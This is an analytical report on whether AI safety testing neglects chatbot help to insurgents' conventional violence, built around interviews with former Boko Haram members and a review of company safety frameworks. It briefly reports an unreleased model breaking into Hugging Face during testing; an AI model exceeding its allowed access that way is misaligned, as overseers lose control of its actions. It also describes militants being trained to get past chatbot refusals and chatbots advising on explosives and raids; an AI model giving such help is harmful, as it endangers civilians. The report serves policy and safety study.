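# AI and the fighting skills of insurgent groups: do safety tests overlook conventional violence?

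## The claim and the concepts behind it

Companies that develop advanced AI models test what the models could help a malicious user do. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because a single successful attack could harm vast numbers of people. Developers then add safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, monitoring and account bans that stop a model or its provider from helping with harm.

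In 2026 several specialists in terrorism argued that this focus leaves a gap. Most terrorists use conventional violence, meaning attacks with guns, explosives, vehicles and drones rather than CBRN materials. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. An AI model that helps an armed group with planning, supply, training or weapons maintenance could make such attacks deadlier without any new kind of weapon. The worry applies most to insurgent groups, which are organised non-state forces that fight a government over time.

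### How its proponents put it

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI to let ever smaller groups use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. He compares this to programming, where AI has made good engineers better, but has also made mediocre engineers good and enabled people who could not program to build software. "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling," he writes. Much of his article concerns AI inside weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets, rather than AI that advises people, but his point about weak actors applies to both.

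Fishman ranks this danger below novel biological weapons and the empowerment of would-be autocrats, but asks that it get more attention than it does now. He attributes the neglect to national security analysts who think first about rivalry between states, and to AI companies that see the government as both customer and regulator. Much of the risk also comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which draw less scrutiny than the leading companies' own products. Fishman discloses a commercial interest in the subject. He co-founded Cinder, a firm that provides safety infrastructure to AI companies.

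In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, contrasts the most dangerous threats with the most probable ones. He argues that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, so the most likely violent misuse of AI is help with more such attacks. He compares pairs of attacks to show how much deadlier they could become. The Boston Marathon bombers killed 5 people by his count and the Oklahoma City bombers 168; the San Bernardino attackers killed 14 and the Paris attackers of 2015 killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist.

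These pairs do not isolate the effect of information. By Brobst's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly through military training, where they practised under instructors, and the Islamic State backed the Paris attackers. Groups favour guns and bombs because these methods already work, so the frequency of such attacks does not prove that AI would improve them.

Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. She told the Washington Examiner, for *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that the emphasis on catastrophic scenarios misses how such groups use AI, which is as an "operational assistant" for everyday problems. Her study documents the group's use of AI but does not measure how much AI improved its capabilities, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools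 to Plan Attacks*.

### Three claims in one

The argument treats three claims as one, though some could be true and others false. All three depend on the idea of uplift, which is how much AI help improves on what the same person or group could do without it.

- The likelihood claim: AI is more likely to give uplift in conventional violence than in CBRN attacks.
- The harm claim: conventional uplift causes more expected harm than CBRN uplift.
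- The attention claim: conventional uplift gets too little attention relative to the harm it causes.

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would cause, so the likelihood claim can be true while the harm claim is false. In an invented example covering ten years, conventional uplift has a 90 percent chance of occurring and would add 5,000 deaths, so the expected number is 4,500. CBRN uplift has a 1 percent chance and would add 2 million deaths, so the expected number is 20,000. Conventional uplift is ninety times as likely but causes less than a quarter of the expected deaths.

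The attention claim may still hold on the same figures. Conventional uplift accounts for 4,500 of 24,500 expected deaths, or about 18 percent. If testers spend 2 percent of their effort on it, they neglect it relative to its harm, even though CBRN remains the larger problem. The attention claim can also hold if the likelihood claim is false. Suppose CBRN uplift has a 50 percent chance of adding 40,000 deaths, and conventional uplift has a 45 percent chance of adding 10,000. Conventional uplift is then both less likely and less harmful, but it still accounts for about 18 percent of expected deaths, so 2 percent of the effort is still too little.

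The proponents differ in how much of this they assert. Brobst makes the likelihood claim outright and wants companies to treat conventional threats as about as important as CBRN, but he doesn't estimate the expected harm. Fishman makes the attention claim but still ranks CBRN and other dangers higher. People who monitor extremists online also support the attention claim. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) says AI companies "underrepresent threats from terrorist exploitation", and Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* says no AI benchmark devoted to terrorism existed until the charity built one.

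Other analysts accept something like the likelihood claim but not the harm claim. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to bring "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", and they add that small probabilities of catastrophe still justify sustained vigilance. Broekaert and Clarke (2026), in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, judge that AI makes the worst cases more severe but has only a moderate effect on the severity of likelier cases, such as help with operational planning. They concede that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects over time. The harm claim depends a good deal on how much these gains compound.

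A threat's share of expected harm is only a rough guide to the share of effort it should get, because effort should go where the next hour of work would prevent the most harm. The first hours spent on a neglected subject may reveal a lot, but they may prevent little harm if the same advice is available from open-weight models that no company can withdraw. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) challenge both camps on the grounds that attention is scarce. They object to a focus on hypothetical catastrophes and also to a focus on AI-enabled terrorism as a whole, which they rank well below cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals.

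### Uplift, baseline and bottleneck

In a harmless example, a farmer gets a diesel water pump of an unfamiliar make and cannot start the engine. Her baseline is what she could achieve with sources other than AI, such as web search, the manual or a neighbour who repairs engines. Suppose that 40 of 100 owners in her position get the pump running within a day using the manual and web search, and that 55 of another 100 do so when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is 15 owners in 100, because 40 would have managed without the chatbot. An uplift trial is an experiment that makes this comparison by giving AI help to some participants and not to others.

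The result depends on the baseline as much as on the model. If every owner has a mechanic next door and 90 in 100 succeed without AI, the same chatbot answers may add almost nothing. A test that only checks whether the answers are correct cannot detect this.

Now suppose the fault is a cracked part that no shop stocks. The part is the bottleneck, the missing resource or skill that limits what the owner can do. Improving anything else helps little, so even with a perfect diagnosis she may still have a pump that doesn't work. Once she gets the part, the bottleneck may become the skill of fitting it.

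A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. The farmer's case has the same structure without the harm. She must find the fault, obtain the part, fit it and test the engine, and she is stuck at one of those steps. Analysts modelling the threat from an armed group can ask which step it fails at today and whether advice would get it past that step. The answer may be quite different for a biological weapon than for a raid on an army post.

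### Written knowledge and practised skill

The main reason to doubt that advice can make someone a fighter is that much of what fighters know is not written down. Brian Jackson has developed this point since 2001, when his *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* applied research on corporate technology adoption to militant organisations. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on as text, pictures or instructions. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice or from a teacher and find hard to put into words. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (Jackson et al., 2005) explains that most activities need both, and that a group that obtains a document has usually taken only the first step.

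Their opening example is the mortars made by the Provisional IRA, the republican armed group in Northern Ireland. The group reportedly drew on military reference books, so it had explicit knowledge early on. Its first weapons still went far off course, failed to explode, or killed the members who fired them. Over years of repeated and often lethal failures, the group's engineers learned what the books had not taught them and changed the designs, and particular cells became expert in using the mortars.

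Michael Kenney, who interviewed militants and security officials in Britain and Spain, makes a similar distinction using two Greek words. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and can be set out in small logical steps in a manual or course. *Metis* is practical know-how that people acquire by doing, and it varies from place to place. Kenney writes in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) that to become competent, militants "must put the book down and practice". His scholarly article *Beyond the Internet* (2010) uses the distinction to challenge the belief that terrorists could train online without camps or practical experience.

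*Metis* is slightly broader than tacit knowledge because it includes familiarity with a place's language and habits, and with how to live there without attracting notice. An insurgent group fighting in its home region generally has this familiarity from the start, but a militant who has fought in a guerrilla war abroad does not automatically have it in a Western city.

Practice also gives the police more chances to notice a group. But a group that practices less to stay hidden makes more mistakes, which the police can also notice. Kenney regards this dilemma as one of the main opportunities for law enforcement.

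These ideas predate chatbots, but unlike a manual, a chatbot can respond to its user. An article from GNET on mass-casualty attacks warns that AI models compress years of academic and practical experience into hours of conversation and can troubleshoot for an inexperienced user. Jackson and colleagues leave room for this possibility, noting that people can sometimes turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, though doing so may take a significant investment. A model that responds to each learner's particular failure might reduce that investment.

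How much an AI's advice helps probably depends on the task. Engine repair suits conversation well because the owner can describe a symptom, try a remedy and report the result. Small-unit tactics are how groups of a few to a few dozen fighters move, coordinate and fight. They suit conversation less because much of the skill lies in timing between people who have rehearsed together, though advice may still improve the plan they rehearse.

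### What a fighting group needs

An armed group needs more than knowledge of either kind. The table marks which of its needs advice can supply directly.

| Need | Can advice supply it? | What advice can and cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | It can find, translate and explain material, with some errors |
| Practised skill | In part | It can diagnose mistakes, but people must still repeat the task |
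| People | No | It can help with propaganda, but recruits join largely through social ties |
| Money | No | It can assist fraud, but someone has to carry out the fraud and move the proceeds |
| Materials | No | It can help a group use and maintain what it already holds |
| Discipline | No | It can suggest rules, which commanders must enforce |
| Secrecy | In part | It can explain precautions, but members must keep to them, and using a chatbot can itself leave evidence |

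Proponents and sceptics draw different conclusions from this list. Brobst says many attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and concludes that better access to information can overcome these problems. Byman and Subrahmanian name almost the same causes, adding stress and inexperience, but conclude that AI cannot eliminate them, because advanced operations also require trust, coordination, security, money and real-world experience. They disagree about what limits attackers. Brobst's best example is an imagined group that captures an unfamiliar weapon and uses AI to find and translate the manual. Those fighters lack only the information, since they already have the weapon, the people and a war to use it in, whereas a lone beginner with the same translated manual would lack nearly everything else.

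### Why an insurgent group differs from a lone attacker

An organisation can learn in ways that an individual cannot. Jackson and colleagues divide this learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it so that the group keeps it when people leave. A lone attacker has no other members to share this work with and may get only one attempt.

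A group can survive its failures and improve. Almost half of the 38 bombs that the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah planted on Christmas Eve 2000 did not go off, but the group made its later bombings substantially more reliable. Groups can also improve by specialising. Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, at first picked teams for special tasks from the circle around its leaders, and improved more broadly after it set up permanent expert units. A group that controls territory can train with less fear of the police, which eases the dilemma that Kenney describes.

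Retention is less certain. The Provisional IRA's director of engineering was captured in 1987 and spent five years in prison, but the group went on producing more effective mortars because others shared his knowledge. But its attempt to build anti-aircraft missiles depended on one American engineer and ended with his arrest. Broekaert and Clarke report that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. AI could make such losses less damaging if a group builds its use into the organisation, as Boko Haram's factions reportedly did by creating dedicated AI units.

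Jackson and colleagues list eight characteristics that affect how well a group learns, including its command structure, its culture, the stability of its membership and its connections to sources of knowledge. AI advice most directly improves the group's connections to knowledge. It may also help members absorb what they find, for example by translating or simplifying it. The group must already have the other characteristics, and an established insurgent group has many of them.

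An established group also has a higher baseline, with veterans to teach recruits, manuals, and sometimes instructors sent by allies. AI may therefore add less to any one task than it would for a beginner, but the group performs those tasks repeatedly. Byman and Subrahmanian expect only modest gains overall, but they say even small improvements matter in some cases, including when a capable group already mounts many attacks.

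## How Boko Haram's factions used chatbots

The fullest account of an insurgent group using AI to fight comes from northeast Nigeria, where jihadists have been at war with the government since 2009. Antonia Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews there with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study, "God has helped us, and so will AI", on 10 July 2026. The title quotes a former commander.

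The factions are rivals. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) belongs to the wider Islamic State movement, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS) is the faction people usually mean by Boko Haram. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, which covers African security.

Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) places the latest in mid-2025. Juelich herself gives summer 2025 and early 2026 in her article for the security publication Lawfare, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). The earlier dates are probably those of the events the interviewees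 described. Those events ran from 2023 through 2024, with one interviewee able to speak about 2025, according to an AFP report, eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Most of the chatbots in these accounts are therefore two or three years older than those available in December 2026.

### Trainers, units and accounts

Visiting trainers introduced both factions to AI. Former ISWAP members described repeated visits between 2023 and 2025 by foreign operatives, whom they called "the white guys". HSToday reports that one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The visitors demonstrated chatbots on a big screen, taught commanders how to use them and get past refusals, supplied laptops with privacy and encryption software, and gave help afterwards. One former commander said he first saw the OpenAI logo at such a session, according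 to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026).

Interviewees repeatedly named the wider Islamic State movement as the source of the training, according to an Al Jazeera article that Dominican Republic Post also ran as *'Just ask Grok'* (2026). Former JAS members said their faction learned through different jihadist contacts.

Both factions then set up dedicated AI units behind the front line and staffed them with experts such as engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered room, where they answered questions, analysed information and trained senior commanders around a laptop. The units had paid subscriptions to several platforms, which they managed with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

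Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to a commander or to the unit. The unit's members queried a chatbot, turned the output into advice and sent it back down. This arrangement covers all four learning processes that Jackson and colleagues describe: the unit acquires answers, its specialists interpret them, the chain of command distributes them, and the faction keeps the ability when a member leaves, as long as others in the unit know the work.

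The choice of staff affects uplift in two ways. An experienced armourer is more likely than a recruit to notice when a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a weapon. But the armourer could also have solved more of the problems without AI, so the baseline for measuring uplift is higher.

Passing questions through a chain of command also loses some of a chatbot's advantage over a manual, because the person with the problem is not the one talking to the chatbot. Bomb-makers seem to have avoided this by keeping laptops beside them and returning to the chatbot each time they ran into difficulty, according to Al Jazeera.

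The visits show that the factions still relied on teachers, at least to get started. ISWAP's members could have opened a chatbot on their own, but they describe being taught with projectors, practical sessions and follow-up support. Juelich suggests that armed groups are passing on knowledge of AI through the contacts they already used to share tactics and teach one another about weapons and drones. A group without those contacts might take much longer to reach the same level of use.

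### What the factions asked for

Former members said that they turned to AI before, during and after operations. The table sorts the uses they reported by purpose.

| Purpose | What former members described | What they said improved |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Advice on raids, and on changing tactics during a fight | Better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, with fewer of their own fighters lost |
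| Weapons upkeep | Identifying captured equipment, learning to use it and dealing with faults | Their grasp of weapons that were new to them |
| Explosives | Help with design and with problems during assembly | Larger explosions and types of device new to the group |
| Logistics | Everyday practical problems, including changes to motorcycles | Efficiency, in general terms |
| Secrecy | Questions about operational security | No specific gain |
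| Review after attacks | Asking what had gone wrong and what to change | Suggestions for the next operation |

The clearest claims are about explosives. Former members said their bombs became more powerful, and Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* adds that they sought advice on drone-delivered explosives. Fighters' impressions are weak evidence of how much more powerful the bombs became. Forensic records of devices from before and after 2023 could provide a better test if investigators could separate the effect of AI from that of new materials or a new bomb-maker.

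Weapons upkeep is the use closest to Brobst's example of the captured weapon and the translated manual. The Nigerian factions had captured such weapons and had fighters ready to use them, so a lack of information could well have been what limited them. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* also lists weapons troubleshooting among the main uses of AI. This evidence doesn't show how many weapons would have stayed out of use without AI, since the factions also had weapons specialists and could have found some manuals through a web search.

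The evidence is weakest for logistics and secrecy. The Washington Examiner reports that AI helped the group overcome logistical obstacles, and several accounts list operational security among the uses. These reports describe what members asked about but give little evidence of whether supplies arrived more reliably or members avoided capture more often.

Juelich told AFP that jihadists had long drawn on the internet, foreign expertise and their own veteran commanders. In her view, chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. Uplift could plausibly come from these two features.

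### From 200 fighters to 20

One former fighter told Juelich that his group had sent 200 men into an attack because it had that many available, and that 60 of them died. "With the help of AI", he said, the group learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. He said it also learned more about coordinating attacks and using smaller units.

The group lost 60 fighters, 30 percent of its force, in the first attack. If a party of 20 lost the same share, 6 would die. Losses per attack would fall from 60 to 6 without anyone becoming a better fighter, and ten such attacks would again kill 60. The smaller parties would have to lose a lower share of their members, or achieve more per fighter, to show that the group had become more skilled. The account does not give the losses or results of the later attacks.

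The advice was probably not new. Armies have written a great deal about what small, coordinated forces can do, and ISWAP and JAS both had experienced commanders. A chatbot may have helped by applying a familiar idea to the group's failure when commanders were willing to listen. The deaths of 60 men were also a strong reason to change tactics, even without advice.

A commander can change overnight how many fighters he sends, but coordination takes longer to develop. In a party of 20, few people can make up for someone else's mistake, so each fighter has to know his part and the junior leaders have to judge when to act. This requires rehearsals, and the factions had veterans who could lead them. A new group that received the same advice might send 20 poorly prepared people and fail.

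Losing fewer fighters per attack could still matter a great deal over time, because survivors keep their experience and can teach others, and the group can attack more often. Broekaert and Clarke concede that small gains can compound, and that applies here even if no single attack by the smaller units was deadlier than earlier attacks.

### The motorcycles and the trench

In the second episode, fighters faced trenches that the Nigerian military had dug to protect its positions. A former ISWAP member said that fighters saw motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died during training and 8 made the jump. After repeated practice, the former member said, "the next time we attacked, we could jump". A newsletter post by dexteringram, *The Handler Was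 the App*, adds that mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, riders practised on trenches they had dug themselves, and the group later took the base.

If those 26 people were all the riders who tried, 69 percent of them died learning by trial and error. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

The idea came from the film, and the chatbot supplied explicit knowledge, such as how to prepare for the jump. Riders still had to learn balance, timing and control at speed, which are tacit knowledge. Either the instructions left out something important or people could not follow them without practice. The Provisional IRA's early mortar crews had the same problem.

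Whether AI gave ISWAP any uplift depends on what the group would have done without it, which is unclear from the account. If the fighters would have tried the jump anyway after watching the film, the advice may have saved some riders and shortened the training. If they would have dropped the idea, the chatbot mainly made a very dangerous plan look feasible, and the group gained a new way to attack but lost 18 of its own members.

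Few violent actors could learn in this way. A lone attacker might die on the first failed jump, and a small cell could not carry on after losing 18 people. ISWAP had enough fighters, motorcycles and mechanics, as well as land to practise on and commanders who could order men to continue.

The episode also shows that safeguards are hard to apply to questions with innocent uses. Stunt riders and hobbyists might ask how to jump a motorcycle over a gap, and Juelich accepts that such a question is not necessarily malicious. By contrast, she says safeguards should have worked for explosives and did not. Much of the help that an insurgent group wants may be like the motorcycle question, which people also ask for harmless reasons.

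### How reliable the accounts are

Several things make the study more credible. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she told France 24 that it takes a lot of trust-building to get people to talk. She interviewed each person about twice on average, so she could return to unclear points. Members of two rival factions, who had little reason to agree on a story, described similar units and uses of chatbots. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that they reinforced her research too.

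The accounts are weakened by their reliance on people's memories of events from several months to about three years earlier. The structure of the AI units adds to the uncertainty. A fighter who received advice from his commander might have heard that it came from AI, but he could not easily tell how much came from the chatbot and how much from the engineer who asked the question. Fighters could also have mistakenly attributed a foreign trainer's own suggestions to AI.

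The interviewees were former members who agreed to talk, so their experience may differ from that of members who stayed. Commanders and technical specialists were the right people to ask because few others had access to the tools, but those who worked most closely with AI may also be the most inclined to think it mattered.

Some former members had motives to exaggerate. A former commander may want to show that he belonged to a formidable organisation, or to credit a chatbot with a bomb he helped make. One former ISWAP commander said, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." Other former members said that chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but considered the refusals manageable. The commander may have meant that the group always got an answer eventually, but his statement leaves out the refusals that others described.

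The largest gap is the lack of a comparison. Juelich does not measure uplift or claim that AI enabled any attack the factions could not have carried out without it. In the same years, the factions received foreign visitors, captured new equipment and gained combat experience, and Nigerian jihadists adapted recreational drones for combat. Any of these could have made attacks more effective. Estimating uplift would require a similar group without AI for comparison, or at least detailed records of attacks before and after the first lessons.

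Daniel Byman went further than the study when he introduced Juelich's Lawfare article by saying that Boko Haram had used AI to "make itself more deadly". The interviews indicate that members believed this, but they are much better evidence that the factions used AI extensively than of how it affected the fighting.

Because these members used older models, their accounts could overstate or understate how much current chatbots would help. Newer chatbots are more capable and might give better advice, but companies may have strengthened their safeguards since the members left. Juelich did not test whether the factions' methods would still work. Her Lawfare article cites a report of 18 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Safeguards therefore still fail in some cases. A later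 section on the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark covers how often current models refuse.

### What the companies said

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner its policies prohibit terrorist and violent extremist activity, and it designs its systems to refuse requests related to building weapons or facilitating violence. When it detects misuse, it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. Anthropic said it relies on automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships. A spokesperson said its safeguards are meant to refuse dangerous requests, including those about attack planning and explosives, and that no single company could counter these threats alone.

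In these statements, the companies describe what they try to do, but they do not say whether either of them found accounts that belonged to the factions, how long such accounts were active or what the chatbots answered. That information could fill some of the gaps in the interviews. Account and payment records could confirm when the factions began using chatbots, and saved conversations could show what came from the chatbot and what came from the specialist.

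Because the factions relied on paid accounts, providers had some opportunity to notice them, which the developer of an open-weight model would not have. But the units used several competing services, so a ban by one provider would have left the others available. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that one provider's strong safeguards do little for society if other companies do not care about safety.

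### The case that militants adopt AI slowly

By June 2025, if Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP's commanders had been receiving lessons on chatbots for up to two years. Yet a GNET article that month described the use of AI by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited a report that ISWAP was using AI to edit videos and written messages. Until recently, according to France 24, experts thought that jihadist groups used AI largely to produce propaganda, disinformation and recruitment material.

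Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) and Broekaert and Clarke (2026) also argue that militants adopt AI slowly and use it mostly for propaganda. This view was reasonable, since armed groups tend to keep methods that already work and the AI use that researchers could see was mostly propaganda. Fortune (2025) reported that militant groups had taken up AI as soon as tools like ChatGPT became widely accessible, and increasingly used it to make realistic-looking photos and video.

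But researchers had mostly inferred how groups like Boko Haram used AI from traces in online forums and messaging channels, which gave them a biased sample. Groups publish propaganda for people to see, while a bomb-maker's questions to a chatbot leave traces mainly in the provider's records and on his laptop. A researcher who monitored only public channels would conclude that groups used AI mostly for propaganda, even if they used it mostly for other things.

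The interviews contradict the claim about propaganda, at least for these two factions. They also undermine the claim about speed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and former ISWAP members say their first lessons took place in 2023. Juelich said that adoption had been faster, more extensive and more systematic than she expected. Both factions organized their use of chatbots by assigning staff, buying subscriptions and setting rules for access.

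Other parts of the sceptics' case still hold. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) reports that Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" for capabilities terrorist groups already have, and does not think it is creating new forms of terrorism. The Nigerian accounts largely fit this description. The factions asked about raids, bombs and captured weapons, all of which they knew before chatbots existed. Even the motorcycle jump was a way to reach a base they were already attacking. The interviews are also consistent with Broekaert and Clarke's judgement that AI has only a moderate effect on the severity of more likely attacks, because a group can adopt a tool quickly and still gain little from it.

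This limits how far the study supports the proponents' likelihood claim, which is about uplift rather than use. The study shows that an insurgent group with access to leading chatbots used them for conventional violence. Some former members also said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, which Juelich treats as a reason to take chemical and biological misuse seriously as well. Her findings therefore do not support moving attention away from CBRN altogether.

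### Evidence from other groups

Boko Haram is "just the start," according to the subtitle of Juelich's Lawfare article. The training network is the best reason to expect chatbot use to spread. The Decoder reports that the Islamic State has offered training in using chatbots since 2023, and an organisation that sends instructors to one affiliate can send them to others. United Nations officials warned the Security Council in February 2026 that the Islamic State and its affiliates were making more use of advanced AI.

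Direct evidence is more scattered. According to Al Jazeera's article, Tech Against Terrorism gained access to a technical forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another how to use AI and get round its restrictions. Their posts do not show that fighters in the field used the advice. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports the same charity's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. However, a cell preparing one bombing has different needs from an insurgent group that fights for years.

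The closest parallel may be Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali that is also fighting a long insurgency. In discussing extremist groups' growing use of AI, DW mentions research on JNIM's drones. It also notes that it is often hard to know exactly how attackers used AI, because security agencies do not release the information. There is no public equivalent for JNIM of the Nigerian interviews, which describe who held the laptops, who asked the questions and what happened when fighters tried to follow the answers.

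## What AI companies and governments test for

Before releasing a new model, the largest AI companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Their published plans include no comparable tests for help with raids, captured weapons and supplies, which is what the Nigerian factions sought.

In a safety framework, an AI company lists the capabilities it considers most dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and commits to certain steps if a model crosses one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote theirs voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one, and New York will too from January 2027.

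### What the three frameworks track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model is Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits to halting development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It places nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier, which it researches but has not set thresholds for.

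Crossing a threshold can slow a company's work and require more computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In response, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also added monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra met the threshold, according to its announcement, *Path to Astra*.

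OpenAI is now revising the framework. The changes it announced in August concern monitoring, security and control of the models themselves during training and use. They do not include a new category of misuse.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage human efforts to control them and AI that automates the work of top research teams. There is no separate threshold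 for cyberattacks.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping protections that include classifiers (filters for dangerous content), access controls, threat intelligence and security for the model's files. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must include its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The report would be a natural place to explain why conventional violence is not among those risks.

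The policy does mention "weapons development" as one of the fields in which AI might replace large teams of researchers, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under that threshold. Even if it added weapons, the test would measure whether a model could do the work of a top-tier laboratory, which is far more than an insurgent group needs to repair a captured machine gun.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers risks from CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that escape human control. A model reaches the main CBRN threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale", which the company does not quantify. Before releasing such a model, Google DeepMind must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, set out its reasoning in a "safety case", and get approval from an internal governance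 body.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier for CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". No other kind of misuse has this tier. Under the framework, a model that helped with a fairly small chemical attack could therefore trigger extra safeguards, while one that helped with a much deadlier series of shootings would not. The company may add lower tiers for other risks, and it continues to look for risks outside its present list.

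All three companies define their weapons thresholds at least partly by uplift over a baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is roughly the best AI of 2023. This kind of comparison is also right for conventional violence, but none of the companies has committed to making it.

### How conventional violence fares against OpenAI's criteria

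OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five published criteria. The AI capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning it could not happen in the same way without frontier AI. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

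Help for insurgent groups probably meets the first two criteria. The Nigerian interviews describe a path from advice to attacks, and researchers could measure uplift at least for tasks such as troubleshooting and planning. Severity is harder to judge. OpenAI does not require the thousands of deaths to happen in one incident, so a long insurgency could qualify, but only if AI's help accounted for thousands of the deaths.

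A weak insurgent group that began to fight like a strong one might count as "net new", even though insurgents already carry out raids and bombings. OpenAI's definition includes outcomes that were previously out of reach for that type of attacker, at that scale or at that cost. The last criterion fits worst because, although each death is immediate and irreversible, the death toll builds up over years, during which governments can respond.

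OpenAI has already excluded persuasion on similar grounds, dropping it from the framework in 2025 because such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger thezvi quoted this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found it unconvincing, partly because a company is still responsible when society also needs to act. The same reply applies to conventional violence. Armies and police are mainly responsible for stopping insurgents, but that doesn't settle how much a developer should find out about its own model.

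### Usage policies and system cards

Companies deal with less severe misuse outside their frameworks, first through usage policies, which set rules for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit terrorist use of their products. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 also names conventional weapons, and Anthropic added high-yield explosives to its list of prohibited weapons the same year. These rules give a company grounds to close an account, but they do not measure how much a model would help the account holder.

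Some test results appear in system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Heath (2026) compared several in *Closing the Gap*. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes extremism as a category in its tests of disallowed content, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers play a malicious user. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has nothing similar. Heath tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant and runs a start-up that turns such tests into advice on governance.

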